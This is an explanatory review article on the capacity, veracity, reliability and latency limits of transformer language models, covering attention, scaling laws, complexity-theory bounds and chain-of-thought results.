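# Limits of Transformer-Based AI in Capacity, Veracity, Reliability and Latency

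## How transformer models work and what scaling changes

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a passage of text, through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position draws information from other positions through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), essentially all large language models in use today depend on it.

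Researchers disagree about how far the transformer design can go, and many argue that it has limits that more data, parameters and computing power will not remove. Four such limits come up repeatedly. Capacity is what a system can compute, store and attend to at once. Veracity is how true its assertions are. Reliability is whether it behaves consistently and fails predictably, which a good average score does not guarantee. Latency is how long a user waits for output.

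### From a prompt to the next token

The 2017 transformer had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Chat models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini keep only the decoder, because it generates text. Suppose a user prompts one of these models with "Paris is in".

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The input layer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The second vector matters because attention computes a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

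Each layer then multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information relevant at that position, the key represents what a token has to offer, and the value is the content it contributes, an intuition that *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) spells out. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the attention formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

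$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key. These scores would grow with d_k, the number of entries in each key, and make training difficult, so the formula divides them by √d_k. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

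The last token, "in", might have the query (2, 0, 1, 0). These numbers are invented, and real vectors are far longer.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| is | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 4) |
| in | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (3.15, 0.85), which comes mostly from "Paris". The vector at the position of "in" now contains information about which city the sentence concerns. A layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines the results. The original transformer used eight heads per layer.

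In a decoder, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so "Paris" gets none from "in", which comes later. The model enforces this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

After attention comes the feed-forward step, which works on each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

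In the original model, the feed-forward step expands the vector's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. The layer adds the output of each step to the vector that went in, so it revises the vector instead of replacing it. The next layer repeats the procedure with different weights. The original decoder had six layers. Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, has 36, according to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026).

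The model converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give "France" 0.8 and "the" 0.1. The software around the network then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw from the likely ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the network's calculation is deterministic and that the randomness comes from this choice. If the software picks "France", it adds the token to the sequence and the model runs again on four tokens. This process, called autoregressive decoding, repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

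### What stays fixed and what grows

Training sets the weights, also called parameters, and in ordinary use they do not change afterwards, whatever a user types. The number of layers is also fixed, so each new token passes through the same number whether it completes "Paris is in" or a step in a difficult proof. The theorems about computational capacity depend on this fixed number of layers.

The context is the set of tokens available to the model while it produces the next one. It grows with each new token, up to a limit called the context window. Qwen3-8B handles 32,768 tokens natively and 131,072 with an extension technique. Recent large models accept more, and *You don't need long context* (2026) lists 256,000 tokens for Kimi K2.6 and up to a million for GLM 5.2.

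Earlier positions never use information from later ones, so the keys and values of old tokens stay the same when a new token arrives. The system can store them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, with this cache, the work for each new token grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The cache takes up more memory as the text gets longer.

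The repeat loop also makes chain of thought possible, where the model writes intermediate reasoning tokens, which are added to its context, before it answers. A thousand reasoning tokens mean a thousand more passes through the same layers, with the text carrying results from one pass to the next. So a model with fixed depth can vary how much computation it does on a problem, provided it writes out the intermediate steps.

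### Training and the software around the model

In the first stage of training, the model processes a huge body of text and gives a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens that followed more probable. The loss measures the model's error as the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The larger of the two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was trained on 33 trillion tokens at this stage.

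In post-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it generates itself. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model produced 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and each answer received a score. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25. Each right answer is then 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it, so the update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. The training signal in reinforcement learning is success at a task rather than resemblance to existing text.

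The models people use are usually wrapped in ordinary software, often called a scaffold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls it a harness and defines an agentic system as the model plus this code. The code composes prompts, keeps track of state, runs tools and calls the model repeatedly until the task is finished. For retrieval, it searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the context. To use a tool such as a calculator, the model writes a request, the scaffold carries it out, and the result comes back as more tokens. None of this requires changing the model's weights.

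### Four kinds of scaling

"Scaling" can mean adding parameters, training data, reinforcement learning, or computation at the time of use. The evidence on each is different.

For parameters and data, the standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

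$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never completely predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Researchers fit the constants A, B and the two exponents to the results of training runs.

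The original constants were inaccurate because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated them using data reconstructed from a published figure. In the new fit, E is 1.8172, the parameter penalty has a coefficient A of about 482 and an exponent of 0.3478, and the data penalty has a coefficient B of about 2,085 and an exponent of 0.3658.

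For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten takes roughly a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss to about 1.886. That cuts the removable loss by more than half but the total loss by less than 5%. The geometric average of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens rises from about 0.14 to 0.15. Adding parameters alone helps less, because with the data held at 1.4 trillion tokens, no number of parameters brings the loss below 1.892.

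This is why Hoffmann and colleagues recommended doubling the data whenever the model doubles in size. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times larger that was trained with the same computation on less data. The recommendation has held up in later work, including *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). The formula is less reliable for forecasting. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted it to the lower-compute runs in the same data, and its predictions deteriorated for higher-compute runs across a fifty-fold gap in computation. The tenfold example above should therefore be read as an illustration of the curve's shape.

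Reinforcement learning seems to follow a different curve. Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate R on held-out problems, as a function of training computation C, fits an S-shape:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling (A and B here are unrelated to those in the loss formula). C_mid is the computation needed to reach half the gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. Calculating the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger models had higher ceilings.

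It is less clear whether training runs usually get near a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a logarithmic law, which has no plateau, fits the observed range about as well as a law with one, because the flattening comes very late. Both laws predicted results reliably up to about twice the computation in mathematics, and less well in coding and planning.

Computation at the time of use means longer chains of thought, or many attempts from which the system selects one. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* that this computation could let a small model outperform one 14 times larger at equal total computation, on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. Extra attempts help little when the chance of success is close to zero. DeepSeek found that, with a larger thinking budget, the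 smaller of its two models came close to the larger on reasoning tasks but stayed behind on tests of knowledge, which the company attributes to the smaller model having fewer parameters.

### Lower loss is not a given ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any one skill. If one token in a thousand is the result of a sum, a model can get every sum wrong and still have a low loss. The loss also measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true.

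In practice, loss predicts task performance only loosely. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found that task performance followed a simple linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. In other cases, it jumped or got worse as models grew, and minor changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data to equal loss have similar abilities, even if their size and architecture differ. A forecast of lower loss is therefore some evidence of better performance in general, but it cannot show whether a particular failure will go away.

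### What "transformer paradigm" can mean

Different critics of the "transformer paradigm" may mean the architecture, training by next-token prediction, output one token at a time, or the whole deployed system with its scaffold and tools. One of these can change while another stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes the training goal but not the architecture. A calculator can correct a deployed system's arithmetic without improving the network's own. Diffusion language models refine many tokens together instead of writing from left to right, yet *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports scaling exponents similar to those of ordinary models.

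Transformer architectures now vary, and a proof about the 2017 transformer may not carry over unchanged to a model such as Kimi K3. Of the 93 layers Kimi lists for this open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 use "linear" attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that those layers keep a fixed-size summary, and only the other 24 have a cache that grows with the context. Kimi K3 also uses a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token.

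Outsiders often cannot check how the leading closed models are built and trained. Google, for instance, has not published the parameter count, architectural details or full training data of Gemini 3 Flash. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on disclosure, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, though the 2025 edition also added new criteria and companies. Training data and training computation were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Claims about the inner workings of closed models therefore rely heavily on evidence from open models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, and on the assumption that the closed models resemble them.

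## What it would mean for a limit to be structural

A limit of the transformer is structural if it follows from a stated part of the design and remains no matter how far developers scale the system. A failure in today's models is not enough to show that a limit is structural, because the model may be too small, its training may be poor, or the task may be impossible for any system.

### Four ways to fail at a drug dose

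Suppose a nurse asks an assistant for the dose of a medicine for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The hospital's guideline gives 15 milligrams per kilogram, so the answer is 300 milligrams. (The medicine and the numbers are invented.)

The assistant can fail on each of the four limits separately. It fails on capacity if the child's file is longer than its context window and the part left out includes a kidney result that calls for a lower dose. It can still be truthful by telling the nurse that the file was too long to read, but she then has no dose to give.

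The assistant fails on veracity if it tells her that the guideline is 50 milligrams per kilogram and recommends 1,000. It might give that answer instantly every time she asks.

Reliability includes handling small changes to the request. An assistant that answers correctly when the nurse gives the weight in kilograms but declines when she gives it in pounds is unreliable, even though it never says anything false.

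Latency can mean the wait for the first token, for each further token or for the finished result. The assistant fails on latency if it takes two minutes to work out the right dose when the nurse has to act within thirty seconds.

These four terms are a working division, not an established taxonomy. A failure of one kind can also lead to a failure of another. For example, an assistant that cannot access the kidney result may then state the wrong dose.

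### The argument in five premises

The case that such failures rule out the transformer as a route to advanced AI needs five premises:

1. Current systems show a failing.
2. The failing follows from the transformer design.
3. Scaling does not remove it.
4. Additions that keep the transformer, such as tools and retrieval, do not remove it.
5. Advanced AI requires its absence.

The first premise is the easiest to test, and the evidence for it goes out of date fastest. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) reported that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. That result covers only the models of 2024, and a newer model that passes would refute the premise unless its developers had trained it on those questions. François Chollet, who created the ARC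 reasoning puzzles, raises this problem in the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*. Language models tended to give the standard answer to the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about three doors, even when someone had altered the puzzle so that the answer no longer made sense. By his account, developers patched such prompts one at a time, and small changes made them fail again. A fair test therefore needs new variants of the questions.

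To support the second premise, a critic must show that the design causes the failing. A theorem can show this if its assumptions match the deployed model, and so can an experiment that changes one part of the design and holds everything else constant. If a different kind of network makes the same errors after the same training, that is evidence against the premise. In his 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described one image system that labelled an apple an iPod because a piece of paper on it read "iPod", and another that mistook an overturned bus for a snowplow. But Marcus was criticising deep learning in general, so these cases do not show that the transformer in particular causes such errors.

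A failing can follow from the design and still shrink with scale. A larger transformer can have more layers, so errors caused by too few layers may become rarer. A failing can also persist with scale for reasons unrelated to the architecture. For example, a model may keep repeating a wrong dose from its training data as it grows. The second and third premises therefore need separate evidence.

The fourth premise may be true of the network but false of the whole deployed system, which can use a calculator to work out the dose and a search tool to fetch the guideline. But these additions can introduce new errors. AAAI's report warns that retrieval from the open web can pull in false information and even satirical stories. The best support for this premise would be a failure that persists when the tools work and the right document is already in the context.

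The fifth is the hardest to defend, because "advanced AI" has no agreed meaning. Human nurses and doctors make dosing errors too, so the requirement is more plausibly an error rate below some threshold than no errors at all. Of those who answered the reasoning questions in AAAI's survey, only 37.4% thought a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. A critic has to name a task that advanced AI must do and show that a system with the failing cannot do it within the required error rate.

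### Where a limit comes from

Some limits come from the task itself. If nobody recorded a child's weight, no assistant can work out a weight-based dose from the file, and the best it can do is ask. The halting problem is a stricter example, because no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. Limits like these also apply to every alternative to the transformer, so they are not a reason to abandon it.

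The architecture sets others, and the fixed number of layers is one candidate.

A limit can also come from training. A network may be capable of representing the correct drug dose and still learn a wrong one, because its objective rewards likely text and an outdated dose appears more often in the training data. Finally, a limit may come from the hardware or the deadline. A model that succeeds when given two minutes in a data centre might fail when the answer is due in five seconds.

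Only limits that come from the architecture support the second premise.

### Four tests

The first test is whether error levels off at a floor above zero as scale grows. Suppose there are four models, each ten times the scale of the one before. If their error rates are 16%, 8%, 4% and 2%, the results show no sign of a floor. If the rates are 16%, 9%, 5.5% and 3.75%, each step halves the distance to a floor of 2%. After two models, these curves differ by only one percentage point, which is less than the standard error of a test with 500 questions. Researchers need a wide range of scales and a large test to distinguish the two curves. They also need an accurate answer key, because if 2% of the "correct" answers are wrong, even a perfect system will appear to have a floor.

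The second test keeps the architecture and changes the training. If the assistant invents doses because its training rewarded confident guesses, rewarding it for declining to answer when unsure should make it invent fewer. If the failure persists after one change in training, a different change may still fix it, so this test can show that training is a cause more easily than it can rule training out.

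The third question is whether a different architecture avoids the failure when it has the same compute, the same training data and comparable tuning. Without these controls, the alternative may do better for reasons other than its architecture. The comparison helps show whether the failure comes from the architecture or from the task, since every architecture will fail if, for example, the file lacks the child's weight.

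The fourth compares the bare model with the model in its scaffold. Researchers should record response time as well as errors, because a scaffold that checks every dose against three documents may replace a failure of veracity with one of latency.

The case for a structural limit would be strongest if the failure rate levelled off above zero, and the failures persisted despite changes in training and the addition of a scaffold but disappeared in another architecture at equal compute. A limit set by a deadline also needs to be tested with more time or faster hardware.

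### A published list of five failures

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, divide the subject differently. They describe five failures of large language models (LLMs) that they say persist with scaling, and trace all five to undecidable problems, too few training examples and finite information capacity. Their more detailed explanations include a wider mix of causes.

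| Failure | Causes that Mohsin and colleagues give | Source of the limit | Nearest constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Questions that no computable system gets right; gaps and errors in the data; grading that rewards guessing | Task and training | Veracity |
| Context compression (using less of the context than the window allows) | Few long-range examples; position signals that fade; diluted attention; cost that grows with the square of length | Training, architecture and hardware | Capacity |
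| Reasoning degradation | Training that rewards likely text or a correct final answer, not valid steps | Training objective | Capacity and reliability |
| Retrieval fragility | Limited room for documents; poor ranking; answers only loosely tied to the documents | Scaffold and context window | Veracity |
| Multimodal misalignment (poor links between text and images) | Text that dominates training, so that visual features adapt too little | Mainly training | Veracity |

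The central theorem on hallucination shows why the source of a limit matters. In the proof, all models are numbered, and so are all questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The result doesn't depend on the architecture, as Mohsin and colleagues say, so it cannot support the premise that the transformer is the cause. Because the "correct" answers are chosen to contradict the models, the proof also gives no error rate for questions about drug doses.

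A second theorem states that each model errs on infinitely many questions, but the printed proof contains a mistake. It pairs question *k* with model *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always model *k*, so it guarantees only one error per model. Pairing the questions with a list in which every model appears infinitely often would fix the proof.

Context compression has several causes. Mohsin and colleagues cite a finding that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained for 128,000 tokens of context, used only about 64,000 effectively. This is partly because long-range connections are rare in training data. In one large collection of web text, cut into windows of 2,048 tokens, fewer than 20% of the training pairs spanned more than half the window.

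Another part is the softmax step in attention, which belongs to the architecture. If a relevant token's score advantage over the others stays fixed as the text gets longer, its share of the attention falls towards zero. To keep half the attention against *N* − 1 equally scored tokens, it needs an advantage of ln(*N* − 1), which is about 6.9 in a text of 1,000 tokens and only doubles to 13.8 in a text of a million. The mathematics does not rule out a model that learns to meet this requirement.

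Mohsin and colleagues nevertheless call the shortfall a "mathematical necessity", which is hard to accept because they also list remedies for it, including training on longer texts, rescaling the position signals and attending to fewer tokens.

Retrieval fragility is a failure of a component added to the model, so it bears more on the fourth premise than on the second. Latency is not one of the five failures, although the paper counts it as part of the overhead of reasoning. Reliability is not listed separately either, because Mohsin and colleagues treat all five failures as limits on it.

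### Who argues what

Public statements about scaling often leave open which premise the speaker accepts. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). LeCun does blame the design, partly because he thinks errors accumulate as a model generates text, and he favours an architecture that predicts abstract representations instead of words or pixels.

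Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field had returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". He was judging where the next advances would come from and did not identify a particular flaw in the transformer. Chollet's complaint about patched prompts and Marcus's examples apply to deep learning more broadly.

Transformer reports the same split among sceptics, with some blaming the architecture and others the training. A common complaint is that AI needs far more experience than people do. The article's writer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. But Waymo's system is not a language model, so the comparison is weak evidence about language models. The article also concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working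 soon, and that LLMs may be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with human-level ability across most tasks.

In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that researchers can still find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, an earlier kind of network. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as support for his long-held view that scaling will not lead to AGI. In the words quoted, Altman predicted a better architecture but did not say that the transformer would fail to reach AGI without one. Fourteen months earlier, by Marcus's account, Altman had claimed that "We now know how to build AGI as it's usually understood", which is close to saying that present methods suffice. Someone could consistently hold both views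 by expecting the transformer to reach AGI and a successor to reach it more efficiently.

The most quoted figure on expert opinion comes from AAAI's survey of 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students and two-thirds mainly affiliated with universities. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes this wording. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed the question to large language models, while TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* described it as asking about adding computing power and data to current models. The original phrase names neither language models nor the transformer, and respondents may have understood it in different ways.

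The 76% may not be a share of all 475 people either, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 36% answered those for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the same report. The survey also predates the report, which was published in March 2025, so newer systems have since replaced the ones respondents were judging.

The survey also asked how to make AI more factual. Research on new neural network architectures ranked highest of the six approaches offered, with 73% of respondents rating it important or very important. External fact-checking tools, which can be used without replacing the transformer, came second with 70%.

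## Computational capacity: what a transformer can work out

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out before it produces a token. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires, makes this limit precise and shows how far a transformer can overcome it by writing out its reasoning.

### Threshold circuits and TC⁰

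A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that turns input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. Given the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, a threshold gate with k = 3 outputs 1 and one with k = 5 outputs 0.

The size of a circuit is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way from an input to the output. Depth corresponds to running time if all gates at the same level work at once.

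Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by a family of threshold circuits whose depth stays constant as n grows and whose size grows no faster than some power of n. Each gate may take any number of inputs. AC⁰ is defined the same way but without threshold gates, and it is provably weaker because its circuits cannot compute whether most of their input bits are 1.

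Theorists usually add a condition called uniformity, which requires one simple procedure to generate all the circuits in a family. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that without this condition, a family could "solve" even undecidable problems. TC⁰ is small, but Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that it includes multiplying, dividing and sorting integers.

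### Why a single pass stays inside TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than log n bits, where n is the input length in tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, which is enough bits to give every position its own number.

The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that attention needs threshold gates because it averages n numbers. A longer text makes each circuit wider but not deeper, so every part takes a constant number of levels. If a layer needs c levels and the model has L layers, the whole pass needs cL levels.

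*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) relaxes the assumption about precision, extending the result to numbers whose length in bits grows as any power of n. With a constant number of bits, transformers can compute only functions in AC⁰, a smaller class. The TC⁰ bound is only an upper limit, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports a conjecture that ordinary transformers cannot solve some problems in TC⁰.

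The limit comes from processing all positions in parallel, which also makes training on trillions of tokens practical. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits, and call this the "parallelism tradeoff". If they are right, an architecture that replaces attention could escape the limit only by giving up some parallelism.

### Five objects and a list of swaps

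Suppose five objects stand in a row, and a model must give their order after a series of swaps.

| Places swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| 3 and 5 | D C E B A |

This way, n swaps take n consecutive steps. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps without knowing the order of the objects. The first two swaps are equivalent to "take the objects from places 2, 3, 1, 4, 5", and the last two to "take the objects from places 4, 2, 5, 1, 3". Applying the second instruction to B C A D E, the result of the first, gives D C E B A, as before.

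Many pairs of swaps can be combined at once, then the results can be combined in pairs, and so on. Four swaps take two rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed.

Constant-depth threshold circuits can find the order of four objects after any number of swaps, but they probably can't do this for five. Huang and colleagues use a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986, which implies that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to log n. If constant-depth threshold circuits could track five objects, they could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

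Most theorists believe that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is not even known whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by some power of the input length. So the claim that one pass cannot track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

### How far a fixed number of layers reaches

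Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned the pairing method into a transformer. Their construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers to track n swaps, where the brackets mean rounding up. It works for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do. A model with 32 layers could handle 64 swaps, and one with 80 layers could handle 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and about 440,000, because it leaves out the rounding.)

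A similar construction decides whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. With 32 layers it handles graphs of 128 nodes, but it also needs n³ blank tokens as workspace for a graph of n nodes. For 128 nodes that is about 2.1 million tokens, more than a million-token context window can hold.

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained transformers on 100 million sequences of a similar tracking task, which uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. According to the line fitted to their results, a six-layer model stays at least 95% accurate for about 23 rearrangements, and a 24-layer model for about 310. Each doubling of this length required 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theory. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements.

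Scaling can therefore raise this limit a lot if it adds layers, but any fixed number of layers is too few once the input is long enough. One way to avoid this is a "looped" model, which repeats its layers more times for longer inputs.

### What written reasoning adds

A model that is allowed to write before it answers can produce the table above line by line. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a few layers are enough to produce it.

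How much reasoning tokens help depends on how many the model generates compared with the input length n. With about log n tokens, or ten for a thousand-token prompt, the model stays inside TC⁰. With a number proportional to n, it can track the five objects through any number of swaps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that with a number that grows as some power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

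One half of that proof shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it writes and the direction in which it moves. To find the current symbol, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what it wrote. The other half is simpler. The model makes a polynomial number of passes, each requiring a polynomial amount of work, so the total time is polynomial and the model cannot solve problems outside P.

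The construction uses an idealised transformer. Its attention divides weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and gives the rest none. Each position can attend to earlier positions but not itself, and normalisation can apply to a chosen part of a vector. Precision must increase with the logarithm of the total length.

| Problem (input length n) | One pass fails on long inputs if | Reasoning tokens known to suffice |
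|---|---|---|
| Order of five objects after n swaps | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Proportional to n |
| Whether a path connects two nodes of a directed graph | TC⁰ ≠ NL (problems solvable with very little memory and lucky guesses) | Proportional to n² |
| Solving a system of linear equations | TC⁰ ≠ P | Some power of n |

Experiments on small models agree with this. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained four-layer transformers to work through up to 128 rearrangements, writing the result after each one, and the models got every answer right. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler of the same length, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 possibilities. The gain therefore came from the content of the tokens. Models trained to write only some of the intermediate results also did no better than chance.

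Several results show that a chain of reasoning can be too short to solve a problem. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, considered a graph made of two separate paths of length L. Given the end of one path, the task is to decide which of two other endpoints lies on the same path. An algorithm that can only look up the neighbours of one node at a time needs at most L − 1 lookups (99 for paths of length 100), but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer (49) it does no better than chance. The theorem carries over to transformers only if each reasoning token does about as much as one lookup, which the researchers assume on heuristic grounds. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite Bavandpour and colleagues, who derived lower bounds on the number of reasoning tokens that transformers with a simplified form of attention need for several common algorithmic problems.

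A majority vote over many short chains of thought is no substitute for one long chain. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that even a polynomial number of constant-length chains leaves accuracy on a graph problem near 50%. The proof again assumes a conjecture, that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that transformers can always solve strictly more problems when allowed slightly more reasoning steps, provided the number of steps is at least n, the length of the input. For example, some problems can be solved with about n^2.1 steps but not with n². A developer who sets a fixed token budget, even one that grows with the prompt, therefore rules out some problems in P.

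### Using one answer to find another

Other theorems concern composition, where the answer to one question is needed to answer the next. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, a text states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on April 15, 1771. The question is when Frédéric's father was born.

In a one-layer transformer, the last position can gather information from the text only once. It has not yet found the father's name then, so it cannot select only his birthday. It would have to collect everyone's birthday at once, and a long list would not fit in its vector. Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved that a one-layer transformer cannot solve such problems when it is too small for the number of possible entries. A second layer solves the problem in this example because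 it can use the name that the first layer found.

For deeper transformers, their argument relied on a conjecture from complexity theory. In December 2024, Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu proved without this conjecture that multilayer transformer decoders cannot solve certain more complicated compositions. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, proving similar bounds for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

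The theorems apply to a model of a given size that answers without intermediate steps, so Quanta Magazine's conclusion that some compositional problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs" is too broad. Peng told the magazine that larger models can solve harder problems but fail on even harder ones. A model that first writes the intermediate answer, "Nicolas Chopin", turns the composition into two simple lookups.

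### Multiplication and the zebra puzzle

Nouha Dziri and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on composition, testing GPT-4 in early 2023. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. The team also tested it on versions of the zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses clues about a row of houses to work out who lives where and who owns which pet. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

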